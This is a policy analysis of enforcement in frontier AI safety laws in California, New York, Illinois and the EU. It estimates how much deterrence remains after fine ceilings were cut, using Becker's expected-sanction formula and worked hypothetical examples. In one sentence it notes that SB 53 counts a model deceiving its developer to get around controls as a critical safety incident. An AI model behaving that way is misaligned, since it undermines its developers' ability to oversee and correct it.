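# Reduced penalties and enforcement powers in AI laws: estimating what deterrence remains

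## The laws, the duties they impose and the powers to enforce them

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union adopted such rules in 2024 as part of its AI Act, followed by California and New York in 2025 and Illinois in 2026. The California and New York statutes deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Both require companies to write, publish and follow their own safety procedures and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but neither prescribes how to build a safe model.

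The duties in AI laws deter a company only if breaking them is likely to cost it more than it gains. Most of these laws lost some of their enforcement powers before they were finalized, so this section sets out what each one requires and who can act on a breach.

### What each law requires

California made the first American attempt with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a full shutdown capability before it began training. The bill would also have required outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A late text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models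 Act*, would have given the state's attorney general access to safety records. Amendments in August 2024 softened the bill's enforcement, and both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. It remains the usual point of comparison, partly because it would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases outright, which its successor in California does not.

That successor is SB 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations, including those in later fine-tuning). A *large* frontier developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar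 year.

Large developers have most of the duties. Each must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, how it responds to them, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only in-house. About every three months, it must send a summary of its internal-use risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's emergency management agency. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt.

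Much therefore depends on what the company chose to promise. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state explicitly mandates specific tests. A vague framework leaves little to violate, and a developer can change an inconvenient one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The incident rule is also narrow, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this narrowing and the good-faith exemption among the amendments to SB 53.

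Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite with lawmakers, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. Most of the new language matches SB 53, including both size thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the main additions. Large developers must file a statement naming their significant owners, and a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, receives reports and can write further rules. The New York law omits California's whistleblower protections.

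Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start of both the audit and the framework duties, a year after the law takes effect. Developers report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

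The EU AI Act is far broader than any of the American statutes, and most of it concerns uses of AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices. Only its chapter on general-purpose models corresponds to those statutes. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

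| Law | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Who can pursue a fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State attorney general | AGORA; Gluck |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State attorney general; DFS office for faulty or missing disclosure statements | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
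| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 1, 2027, in part | 72 hours | State attorney general | Davis Wright Tremaine; Illinois Senate Republicans |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Without undue delay | European Commission | Text of the Act |

### The tools of enforcement

All of these laws rely on civil penalties, which a company must pay to the government without anyone having to prove a crime. The fine ceiling is the largest civil penalty a statute allows for one violation. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) reproduces the penalty section of SB 53, which sets the ceiling at $1 million and ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so a court may well award less. The section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company must still report incidents to the state, but the section provides no fine if it doesn't.

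An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, such as withdrawing a model until the company finishes the tests it skipped. For a company that earns billions from its models, a few weeks off the market could cost much more than the fine. Gluck lists injunctions among the remedies open to New York's attorney general, while California's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

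Criminal penalties are fines or prison terms imposed after a conviction, and an executive can face them personally. None of the three state laws relies on them to enforce its safety duties. An earlier draft of SB 1047 did, by expanding the crime of perjury, according to a summary on the legislative database LegiPlex.

Some statutes also give companies a cure period, a fixed time after official notice in which they can fix a violation and owe nothing. Texas's general AI statute of 2025 allows 60 days, while SB 53's penalty section has no cure period. When a company can undo a violation, a cure period makes the first offence nearly free, because waiting for the notice costs no more than complying on time.

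The laws also differ in who can enforce them. An attorney general (AG) is a state's chief legal officer, elected in California, New York and Illinois, whose office also handles consumer fraud, antitrust, pollution and much else. A specialised agency works in one field, hires people who understand it, and can often demand documents long before anyone files a lawsuit. The EU's AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, is close to this model. California's emergency office collects reports but cannot sue. New York's DFS office can fine a developer $1,000 a day over a missing or false disclosure statement, but the AG must sue to obtain penalties for breaches of the safety duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois AG's enforcement power as exclusive. Members of the public cannot sue under any of the three state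 laws.

Lawmakers weakened these penalties and enforcement powers in four ways. They cut the maximum fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act by more than half. Before SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, they restricted the state's power to act before harm occurs, removed criminal penalties, and dropped plans for a specialised enforcement body.

### One violation, from the act to the payment

Suppose a California developer promises in its framework that outside experts will check whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before it is released. The experts are three weeks behind and a competitor has just launched, so managers release the model without the check. The same day, they publish a transparency report saying the company followed its framework. Under SB 53, the company has failed to comply with its own framework and made a false statement about its compliance, and the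 AG does not have to show that anyone was hurt.

An enforcement case can fail at the outset. If the company promised outside checks only "where practicable" in its framework, it may not have broken its promise. If its revenue last year was $480 million, it falls below the threshold for the penalty section.

Someone outside the company also has to find out. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, although they must keep the originals for five years. The company writes the summaries that go to the emergency office, and these are confidential. The most likely source is an employee, and SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general if their jobs include responsibility for safety incidents. Amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, so the law would not protect the outside experts in this example, who would be contractors.

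The information then has to reach someone who can sue. A California employee can write directly to the Attorney General, but New York incident reports go to the office in the Department of Financial Services, which decides whether to pass them on.

The attorney general's lawyers must next decide whether the case is worth their time. They have other cases, the defendant can afford a long lawsuit, and the statute caps what they can win. If they decline, nobody else can recover the penalty.

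If enforcers sue, they have to prove the breach. The company will argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, or that the framework allowed exceptions. It may offer to settle for well below the maximum penalty, and a busy enforcement office has reason to accept.

Even if an enforcement case succeeds, the size of the penalty is uncertain. A judge who weighs severity may treat a late test as minor if it injured nobody. The penalty section also sets a ceiling "per violation" without defining what counts as one violation, so a skipped check could count once, or once for every day the model stayed on sale. Appeals may delay payment until years after the release at issue.

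### How large the developers are

Whether that payment matters to a company depends on the company's size. The range starts at $500 million in revenue, because developers below that threshold face no civil penalty under SB 53. OpenAI is near the top, though its revenue is hard to determine.

Most published revenue figures for OpenAI are unaudited run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that the company's run rate had passed $40 billion. In late September, Axios's *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI told investors that the September run rate was almost $50 billion, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

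The gap arose because Anthropic, the maker of Claude, counts sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, and OpenAI does not. Investors had scaled OpenAI's August figure up to $40 billion to make the two companies comparable, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. When OpenAI later told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they applied that growth to the scaled-up figure, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). If the 70% covers the same weeks, OpenAI's own method would have given about $29 billion for August. The $40 billion figure was probably too high when it appeared.

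It has since become a fair one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, puts the run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly level with September. The November figure comes from unnamed people, but OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, publicly gave nearly the same number for the end of September. OpenAI earned $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to a single unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four such quarters would total $40 billion, a cautious estimate of annual revenue at the late-2026 pace.

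Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company filed them with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Which of these numbers one uses matters in the EU, where the fine ceiling for a large company is a percentage of its worldwide turnover, but makes almost no difference where the ceiling is a few million dollars.

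## How to calculate whether a penalty deters

A company's revenue shows how easily it could pay a fine, but not whether the fine would deter a violation. The standard way to assess deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which proposed that a person breaks the law when he expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In this theory, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2007) surveys the large literature that followed. One of the main questions in that literature is how to adjust a penalty when the state catches only some violators.

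### The formula

A violation pays when

G > pS + qL

G is what the company gains, in savings or earnings, by not complying. S is the fine and p is the probability of enforcement, so pS is the expected sanction. L is the outside costs, such as lost customers or lawsuits under other laws, and q is the probability that they follow.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use nearly the same rule for data protection, in which a company complies when compliance costs less than ρ(F + L), where ρ is the probability of incurring both the fine F and the further loss L. Using one probability for both is slightly too simple for AI laws. Customers can leave over a news story that never leads to a lawsuit, and a company that settles quietly may pay only the fine.

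G is the term people most often skip, and it varies greatly from one violation to another. The California developer that released its model three weeks early, without the outside check it had promised, has annual revenue of $40 billion, or about $2.3 billion every three weeks. Most of that comes from customers who would have paid for its older models anyway. If, for illustration, the new model adds 1% to revenue and half of the addition is profit, the early release is worth about $11.5 million, plus any experts' fees the company avoids. If the same company instead failed to send the state its quarterly summary of internal risks, it would save some staff time, worth perhaps $50,000. The first gain is more than 200 times the second, although both violations fall under the same statute and the same penalty ceiling.

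G should also be net of any commercial losses from skipping safety work. In the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI system bear costs when it is unsafe, so its developer can charge them more for a safer one. A developer that skips safety work loses some of that income, which makes the violation less attractive even without a regulator.

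### The chance of paying, and the amount

The enforcement probability, p, is the product of three chances: that someone detects the violation, that the authorities sue once they know of it, and that they win if they sue. If half of all violations are detected, the attorney general sues over half of those, and 80% of the suits succeed, then p = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. The company has an 80% chance of paying nothing, even though the odds of enforcement at each step are fairly good. If the attorney general sues over only one in ten known violations, p drops to 0.04, and winning every suit would raise it only to 0.05.

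That middle step may be a problem in California. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that cases enforcing AB 2013, the state's law on disclosing training data, would take a lot of resources and that the state government has little expertise in AI.

S is the amount the company should expect to pay if it loses or settles, which may be well below the ceiling. It can also exceed the ceiling for a single violation, because SB 53 doesn't make clear how to count violations, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. For the model released three weeks early, the maximum is $1 million if a court counts one violation and $21 million if it counts one per day, a difference that matters more than most of the bargaining over the ceiling did.

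A delayed fine costs a company less because the company can use the money until it has to pay. The value today of a fine S due in t years is S/(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly return the company earns on its money. At 10% a year, a $1 million fine due in five years costs about $620,000 in today's money. At 20%, which a fast-growing company might earn, it costs about $400,000. The company receives the gain from an early release at once, so that gain is not discounted.

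Big companies can contest fines for years, and they sometimes win. Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and a court annulled the fine in March 2026, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. A company pays its lawyers whether or not it wins, so their fees belong in L.

### Two aims for a fine

A legislature can remove the expected profit from a violation by setting the fine at G/p or higher, so that pS is at least G. Becker traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that a punishment should harm the offender more than the offence benefits them. With p at 0.2, the fine would have to be at least $250,000 for the missing risk summary and $57.5 million for the early release.

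The other aim is to make the company bear the harm it causes or risks. The fine is then h/p, where h is the harm. The company pays with probability p, so its expected fine is p × h/p, which equals h. Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, gives the example of a driver whose speeding costs society €15 and who has a 50% chance of getting caught, so the fine should be €30. Becker would add the cost of catching the offender.

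A harm-based fine prevents only violations that benefit the company less than they harm everyone else. Oxera therefore thinks fines based on the offender's benefit deter better, especially where that benefit might exceed the harm.

For a frontier model, h has to be an expected harm, since a breach of SB 53 usually injures nobody. If skipping the outside check adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion disaster, h is $1 million and the fine should be $5 million. The company's expected fine would then be $1 million, but it would still release early to gain $11.5 million. Some economists would accept that outcome, though a legislature that orders companies to keep their safety promises presumably would not.

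The harm-based fine is also nearly impossible to calculate for these laws. Nobody knows whether the added risk is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, and the lower figure reduces the right fine from $5 million to $50,000. Staff time, consultants' fees and weeks of sales are far easier to estimate, so the gain from a violation is the better measure. Harm still matters for judging how serious it is that a fine no longer deters a violation.

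Both rules fail when something prevents the state from collecting enough. *The Institutional Window* (2026) analyzes this problem for AI contracts, where the damages two companies agree on in advance must equal the loss divided by the chance of establishing fault. The most that can be recovered is the lowest of several limits: what courts will enforce as agreed damages, what the law otherwise permits, and what the company at fault can pay. Under a frontier AI statute, the maximum fine is usually the lowest limit, at least for developers this large.

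### Why a share of revenue is a poor test

To show that a fine is too small, people usually divide it by the company's revenue. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025), a study of data-security rules, measures the impact of penalties on a business this way, using Meta as its benchmark for the largest possible fines. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026) applies the same ratio to drug companies. Pfizer's government penalties from 1991 to 2021 totaled $4.8 billion, about 9% of a single year's revenue, which the study concludes was too little to prevent future misconduct.

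That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio, which would be 9% whether the $4.8 billion exceeded everything Pfizer earned from the conduct or was only a tenth of it. Indivior, a much smaller drug company in the same study, paid penalties worth more than one and a half years of its revenue. Even so, the conduct could have looked profitable beforehand, depending on what Indivior stood to earn and how likely it was to get caught.

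The same mistake is easy to make with AI developers. A $1 million fine is only 0.0025% of $40 billion, but with p at 0.2, the expected sanction is $200,000, four times what the company saves by not sending its risk summary. Skipping the summary would therefore lose the company money on average, however rich it is. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $10 million fine would be a painful 2% of a year's sales, but it would not deter an early release worth $50 million in profit, because the expected sanction would be only $2 million.

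Revenue matters when the gain from a violation grows with sales. The profit from releasing a model early does, so a fixed ceiling on fines deters early release less as a company grows. The EU's percentage ceilings avoid this problem. The cost of writing an incident report hardly grows at all, so a fixed fine can keep deterring missing reports for years.

Competition economists compare fines with gains directly. *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* did so for 64 price-fixing cartels that the European Union condemned between 1975 and 2009. It estimated a "restitution" fine equal to each cartel's illegal profit, which would be enough if authorities caught every cartel, and a higher "dissuasive" fine to account for cartels that escape detection. It describes overenforcement as a myth in its full title. *Are cartel fines optimal?*, by Allain, Boyer and colleagues, was more favourable to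 the European Commission. It took into account how fines affect members' temptation to betray a cartel, and estimated that recent fines were high enough to deter in a significant number of cases. Comparing fines with gains therefore doesn't settle whether fines deter, but it focuses the debate on the right question.

### Which violations a lower fine affects

Lawmakers who cut a fine from S1 to S2 change less than the size of the cut suggests. Before the cut, a violation pays if G is above pS1 + qL. Afterwards, it pays if G is above pS2 + qL. Violations worth less than the new amount were unprofitable and remain so, while those worth more than the old amount paid all along. The cut changes a company's decision only when

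pS2 + qL < G < pS1 + qL

With p at 0.2, no outside costs and a fine cut from $10 million to $1 million, this band runs from $0.2 million to $2 million. The missing risk summary, worth $50,000, lies below the band, so even the lower fine deters it. The early release, worth $11.5 million, lies far above it, so even the original fine would not have deterred it. An outside evaluation costing, say, $700,000 that the company could drop without moving its release date lies within the band, so the cut makes dropping it profitable.

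The table shows how the band moves when the other terms change. The cut is from $10 million to $1 million throughout.

| Enforcement probability (p) | Expected outside costs (qL) | Gains for which the cut changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | $0.2 million to $2 million |
| 0.01 | None | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.2 | $5 million | $5.2 million to $7 million |
| 0.2 before the cut, 0.1 after | None | $0.1 million to $2 million |

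When p is very low, the band nearly vanishes. Companies hardly ever pay the fine, so it wasn't deterring much, and cutting it removes little deterrence. Outside costs move the band upwards without widening it. If they are large enough, a violation worth $1 million stays unprofitable whatever happens to the fine.

The last row allows for the possibility that an attorney general who can win only a tenth as much may bring fewer cases, which would extend the band downwards. Lower penalties could also make enforcement more likely, since Becker points out that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe. But for companies this wealthy, reluctance to impose $10 million seems less likely than a drop in cases.

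A 90% cut in the fine does not necessarily remove 90% of the deterrence. The loss depends on how many violations have gains inside the band, and there are no public data on that. A practical approach is to estimate what a company would gain by breaking each of a law's duties. A company can also comply partly with some duties, such as by testing for two weeks instead of four. For those duties, it matters whether the fine rises with the seriousness of the breach, as it does under SB 53. If the fine were the same for any breach, a company that had decided to cut its testing short would have little reason to do even two weeks.

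More enforcement can make up for only part of a reduction in the fine. Even if punishment were certain, a $1 million fine could not deter a violation worth more than $1 million unless the violator faced other costs or a court counted several violations. To bring the expected sanction back to $2 million, the probability of punishment, p, would have to be 2, which is impossible. A low cap on fines is a serious restriction in Becker's theory because it rules out rare but very large fines. If offenders care only about the average outcome, such fines are the state's cheapest deterrent, because catching people costs money and raising a fine does not.

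### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Companies respond to the probability of enforcement they perceive, even if it is wrong. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of a €1 million fine with a 1% chance of being imposed, an expected loss of only €10,000, and stresses that a firm must believe it has a considerable chance of getting caught. Under a new statute, managers have few past cases to judge by. If they think the probability is 0.05 when it is really 0.2, a $1 million fine deters only violations that would gain them less than $50,000. One well-publicized suit could correct that impression, and the added deterrence could be worth far more than the penalty collected.

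How much a penalty deters also depends on attitudes to risk. A 20% chance of paying $1 million and a 2% chance of paying $10 million have the same expected cost. Becker showed that the larger, less likely fine is the stronger deterrent for people who dislike risk, and the smaller, likelier fine for people who like it. He cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the severity of punishment, which suggests that those offenders liked risk. Corporate boards may not. A company with $40 billion in revenue has little reason to give a possible loss of $1 million or even $10 million more or less weight than its expected cost, so multiplying the fine by its probability should work reasonably well at this scale. It would be less reliable for a penalty that could threaten the company's survival.

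A harder problem is that companies act through managers, whose interests may differ from the company's. A product manager whose bonus depends on the release date receives much of the benefit of an early launch, while shareholders pay the fine, possibly after the manager has left. Raising the fine from $1 million to $10 million may not change the manager's decision unless the board passes the cost on to the manager through pay or dismissal. Conversely, a compliance officer who would lose her job over a false statement to the state may refuse to sign it, even if the expected sanction for the company is trivial. Predicting what such people will do requires running the formula again with their own gains and losses.

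Many people who have worked in a company will object that nobody there multiplies probabilities before deciding whether to file a report. Companies often obey the law because their lawyers tell them to or because they care about their reputation, and they often break it because they are confused about what it requires. *Improving Privacy Protection* similarly argues that, for data rules, threats suit deliberate violators, while firms that do not understand the law may need information more than punishment.

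Becker anticipated part of this, writing that his approach does not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation". He argued elsewhere that impulsive shoppers may cut back as much as careful ones when a price rises. People can respond to costs without calculating them precisely. For example, a lawyer who tells a launch meeting that the worst case is a $1 million fine has already done a rough version of the calculation.

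This reply is good on the direction of the effect, but at least one case is hard to reconcile with it. Oxera describes a day-care centre that began charging parents 10 shekels for collecting their children late, after which more of them came late. The fine was less than the 15 to 20 shekels a babysitter charged per hour, so its failure to deter is unsurprising, but the increase in lateness is harder to explain. Oxera suggests that parents felt less guilty once they were paying. On that account, the fine raised S slightly but lowered L, which had included guilt. A company might likewise start to treat a small statutory fine as the price of a violation it would once have ruled out.

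So the edges of the band are uncertain, and the formula can't be used to predict whether a company would commit a violation worth $300,000 when the expected sanction is $200,000. It is much more reliable when the gain and the expected sanction are far apart. The early release is worth more than 50 times the expected sanction under a $1 million ceiling. Even managers certain of punishment would come out more than $10 million ahead if they paid a single fine and no outside costs followed.

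## How far the fine ceilings were cut

An earlier version of SB 53 set the limit on that single fine at $10 million, ten times the enacted figure. New York also cut its ceilings by 90%, and Illinois later adopted New York's reduced amounts. The EU raised some of its ceilings and lowered others.

### The ceilings in each draft

SB 1047 based its fines on the cost of the model. The draft of April 8, 2024, reproduced in California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), let a court fine a developer up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30% for any later violation. The version with the August amendments, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), kept both percentages but applied them only to the cost of training compute at average cloud prices, so spending on data, for instance, no longer counted.

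The same amendments limited these fines to violations that injured or killed someone, involved theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Some breaches of the whistleblower rules still carried a separate penalty set by the Labor Code. For a developer's other violations, such as a skipped audit that caused no harm, the maximum fine fell from 10% of development costs to zero. SB 53 is tougher here because its $1 million maximum applies even when nobody is hurt.

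SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million. The maximum fine for such a model would therefore have exceeded $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, and would have risen with the cost of training. Auditors and companies that rent out large computing clusters would have faced small fixed maximums, with an overall limit of $10 million for related violations.

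SB 53 replaced the percentages with a dollar amount. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 11, 2025), lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". Wiener gave the $1 million figure when he presented the amended bill at a hearing that CalMatters transcribed.

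It is less clear how the $10 million ceiling worked. California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the September 2 draft, describes the penalty as "unspecified", possibly because staff reused wording from before lawmakers agreed on a number. The committee lists the reduction without explaining whether $10 million had applied to every violation or only to the worst. The enacted text, also available as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, has one ceiling of $1 million for deliberate and accidental violations alike, though a court could treat intent as part of a violation's severity. It has no $10 million tier for knowing violations, although some summaries of SB 53 include one and earlier drafts may have had one.

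New York's original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same amounts for a $100 million training run. The amended act lowers the maximums to $1 million and $3 million (New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026)). Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, so the higher maximum for repeat violations may have been a concession to the legislature. The firm also describes fines for a first violation as "starting at $1 million," but that amount is the maximum.

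Illinois used the same two ceilings, $1 million and $3 million. A late Illinois General Assembly draft of SB 315 sets them in Section 25 and adds failure to complete an annual audit to the list of violations. Latham & Watkins gives the same figures for the signed law.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules on general-purpose models, so the EU had no fine ceiling for frontier models that could be cut. The proposal's highest fine, for banned uses of AI, was €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The final Act raised that to €35 million or 7%. It lowered the ceiling for most other violations from €20 million or 4% to €15 million or 3%, and the ceiling for giving authorities incorrect information from €10 million or 2% to €7.5 million or 1%. When lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models, they set the same ceiling as for most other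 violations, €15 million or 3%.

| Law and version | Ceiling, first violation | Ceiling, later violations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | 10% of development cost, excluding labor | 30% of the same cost |
| SB 1047, final text | 10% of training compute cost, only after harm or an imminent threat | 30%, on the same condition |
| SB 53, earlier version | $10 million at most | $10 million at most |
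| SB 53, enacted | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, original | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act, amended | $1 million | $3 million |
| SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Same |

For some companies and some conduct, the cut was larger than the table shows. SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million during the same negotiations, so a developer with $300 million in revenue could no longer be fined. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. An independent start-up that spends $200 million on training before it sells anything would have met that definition, but under the amended law it can't be fined until its revenue passes $500 million.

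Narrower duties had a similar effect. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required companies to report theft of a model's core code, or tampering with it, if the incident could create safety risks. A change on September 5 limited this to intrusions that cause injury or death, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A developer no longer risks a fine for failing to report a theft in which nobody was hurt, whatever the ceiling is.

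### The ceilings as a share of revenue

Expressing each maximum fine as a share of revenue lets us compare limits set in dollars, euros and percentages, though that share is a poor measure of deterrence. The table uses two example companies, one just above the $500 million threshold and one that earns $40 billion a year.

| Ceiling | Amount | Share of $500 million revenue | Time to earn it at $40 billion a year |
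|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; RAISE and SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 13 minutes |
| RAISE and SB 315, later violations | $3 million | 0.6% | 39 minutes |
| Original RAISE, first violation; SB 1047, $100 million training run | $10 million | 2% | 2.2 hours |
| Original RAISE, later violations; SB 1047, repeat, $100 million run | $30 million | 6% | 6.6 hours |
| SB 1047, $1 billion training run | $100 million | 20% | 22 hours |
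| SB 1047, repeat, $1 billion run | $300 million | 60% | 2.7 days |
| EU, general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's turnover | About 3% | 11 days, if turnover was also $40 billion |

The original New York amounts were severe for the smaller company. A repeat violation could have cost it 6% of a year's revenue, about twice the EU maximum. For the larger company, the EU maximum of $1.2 billion is 40 times New York's original maximum and 1,200 times California's fine for one violation. A fixed amount can't suit both companies. When California replaced SB 1047's percentages with dollar amounts, it gave up a ceiling that would have risen as the industry grew.

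The EU percentage is also weaker when revenue is growing quickly, because it applies to worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, not to the current run rate. If a company earned $10 billion last year and is now earning at a rate of $40 billion a year, its ceiling is $300 million, less than three days' revenue. But in EU competition cases, the preceding year is the one before the Commission's decision, not the one before the violation. If the same reading applies to AI, a case that takes two years could end with a much higher ceiling than the company faced when it broke the rules.

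SB 1047 would have tied its maximum fine to training costs. A developer that spends $1 billion on training a model probably expects to earn far more than that from it, so the maximum fine would have tended to grow with the gain from releasing the model early.

### How many violations a court counts

SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts set a maximum fine per violation but don't define a violation. They list what can lead to a fine: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. The simplest reading is that each instance counts as one violation. On that reading, the developer in the example that skipped its promised outside check and then published a report saying it had followed its framework committed two violations, for a maximum of $2 million in California.

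If the same company sent none of its four quarterly risk summaries for a year, it would have failed to transmit four documents and could be fined up to $4 million. It would also have saved four times as much staff time as it would by skipping one summary. Counting by document raises the fine and the gain together, so it barely changes whether each omission is profitable.

If a court counts violations by day, one decision can produce many fines. But even if it counted all 21 days of the early release, the expected sanction at an enforcement probability of 0.2 would be $4.2 million, well below the $11.5 million the release was worth. The court would have to count 58 violations to make the release unprofitable.

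The statutes give some support to companies that argue against daily counting. In both New York and Illinois, a developer that fails to file its ownership disclosure owes $1,000 for each day it is late. Legislators evidently knew how to write a daily fine but did not write one for breaches of the safety duties. California's penalty section has no daily fine, so the argument is weaker there. SB 53 also lacks the limit on related violations that SB 1047 had for auditors and cluster operators, so the attorney general can ask for a separate fine for every violation the court will recognize.

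SB 53 penalizes making a false statement, which a company does once however many people read it. Counting a violation for each user would produce absurd totals. If a million people read a false statement on a developer's website, fines of $1 million each would total $1 trillion. Counting by customer is more plausible under general consumer law, where the maximum fine per violation is usually far lower.

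The word "subsequent" is also ambiguous in both the New York text and the Illinois draft. If the attorney general sues over four missing summaries at once, the second, third and fourth may each carry the $3 million ceiling, for a maximum total of $10 million. But if a violation is subsequent only when it follows an earlier judgment, the maximum is $4 million. A repeat offender would face the higher ceiling on either reading, while a company sued for the first time has a strong reason to argue that an earlier judgment is required.

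### What courts impose

New Jersey sued a car dealer, BM Motor Cars, for violating consumer law and a 2018 settlement with the state. In October 2025, the trial court found 511 violations and imposed the maximum fine for each, which was $10,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, even within the same lawsuit. The fines totaled $10.19 million, about ten times SB 53's maximum for one violation, although New Jersey's maximum per violation was far lower.

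The court had not let the dealer respond to the state's request for maximum penalties, and it agreed to reconsider the fine, according to Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's blog. In January 2026 it reduced the fine to $793,500. The dealer asked for another reduction, arguing that no consumer had complained and that it could not afford the reduced amount either. In April the court cut the fine to $155,800, less than 2% of the original.

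AI developers can't count on the second reduction, which depended on the danger of bankruptcy, so the first is more relevant. The dealer had not yet claimed it was unable to pay, and the judge thought it had acted in bad faith, harmed public trust and ignored its earlier settlement. Even so, he found the maximum far too high and imposed about 8% of it. A developer with no record of violations, whose breach hurt nobody, would have better arguments for leniency than the dealer did.

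If a California court also imposed 8% of the maximum, the fine under a $1 million ceiling would be $80,000. With an enforcement probability of 0.2, the expected sanction would be $16,000, less than the $50,000 a developer saves by not sending its quarterly risk summary. Not sending the summary would then be profitable, although a full $1 million fine could deter it. To deter it at that probability, the court would have to impose at least $250,000, a quarter of the ceiling.

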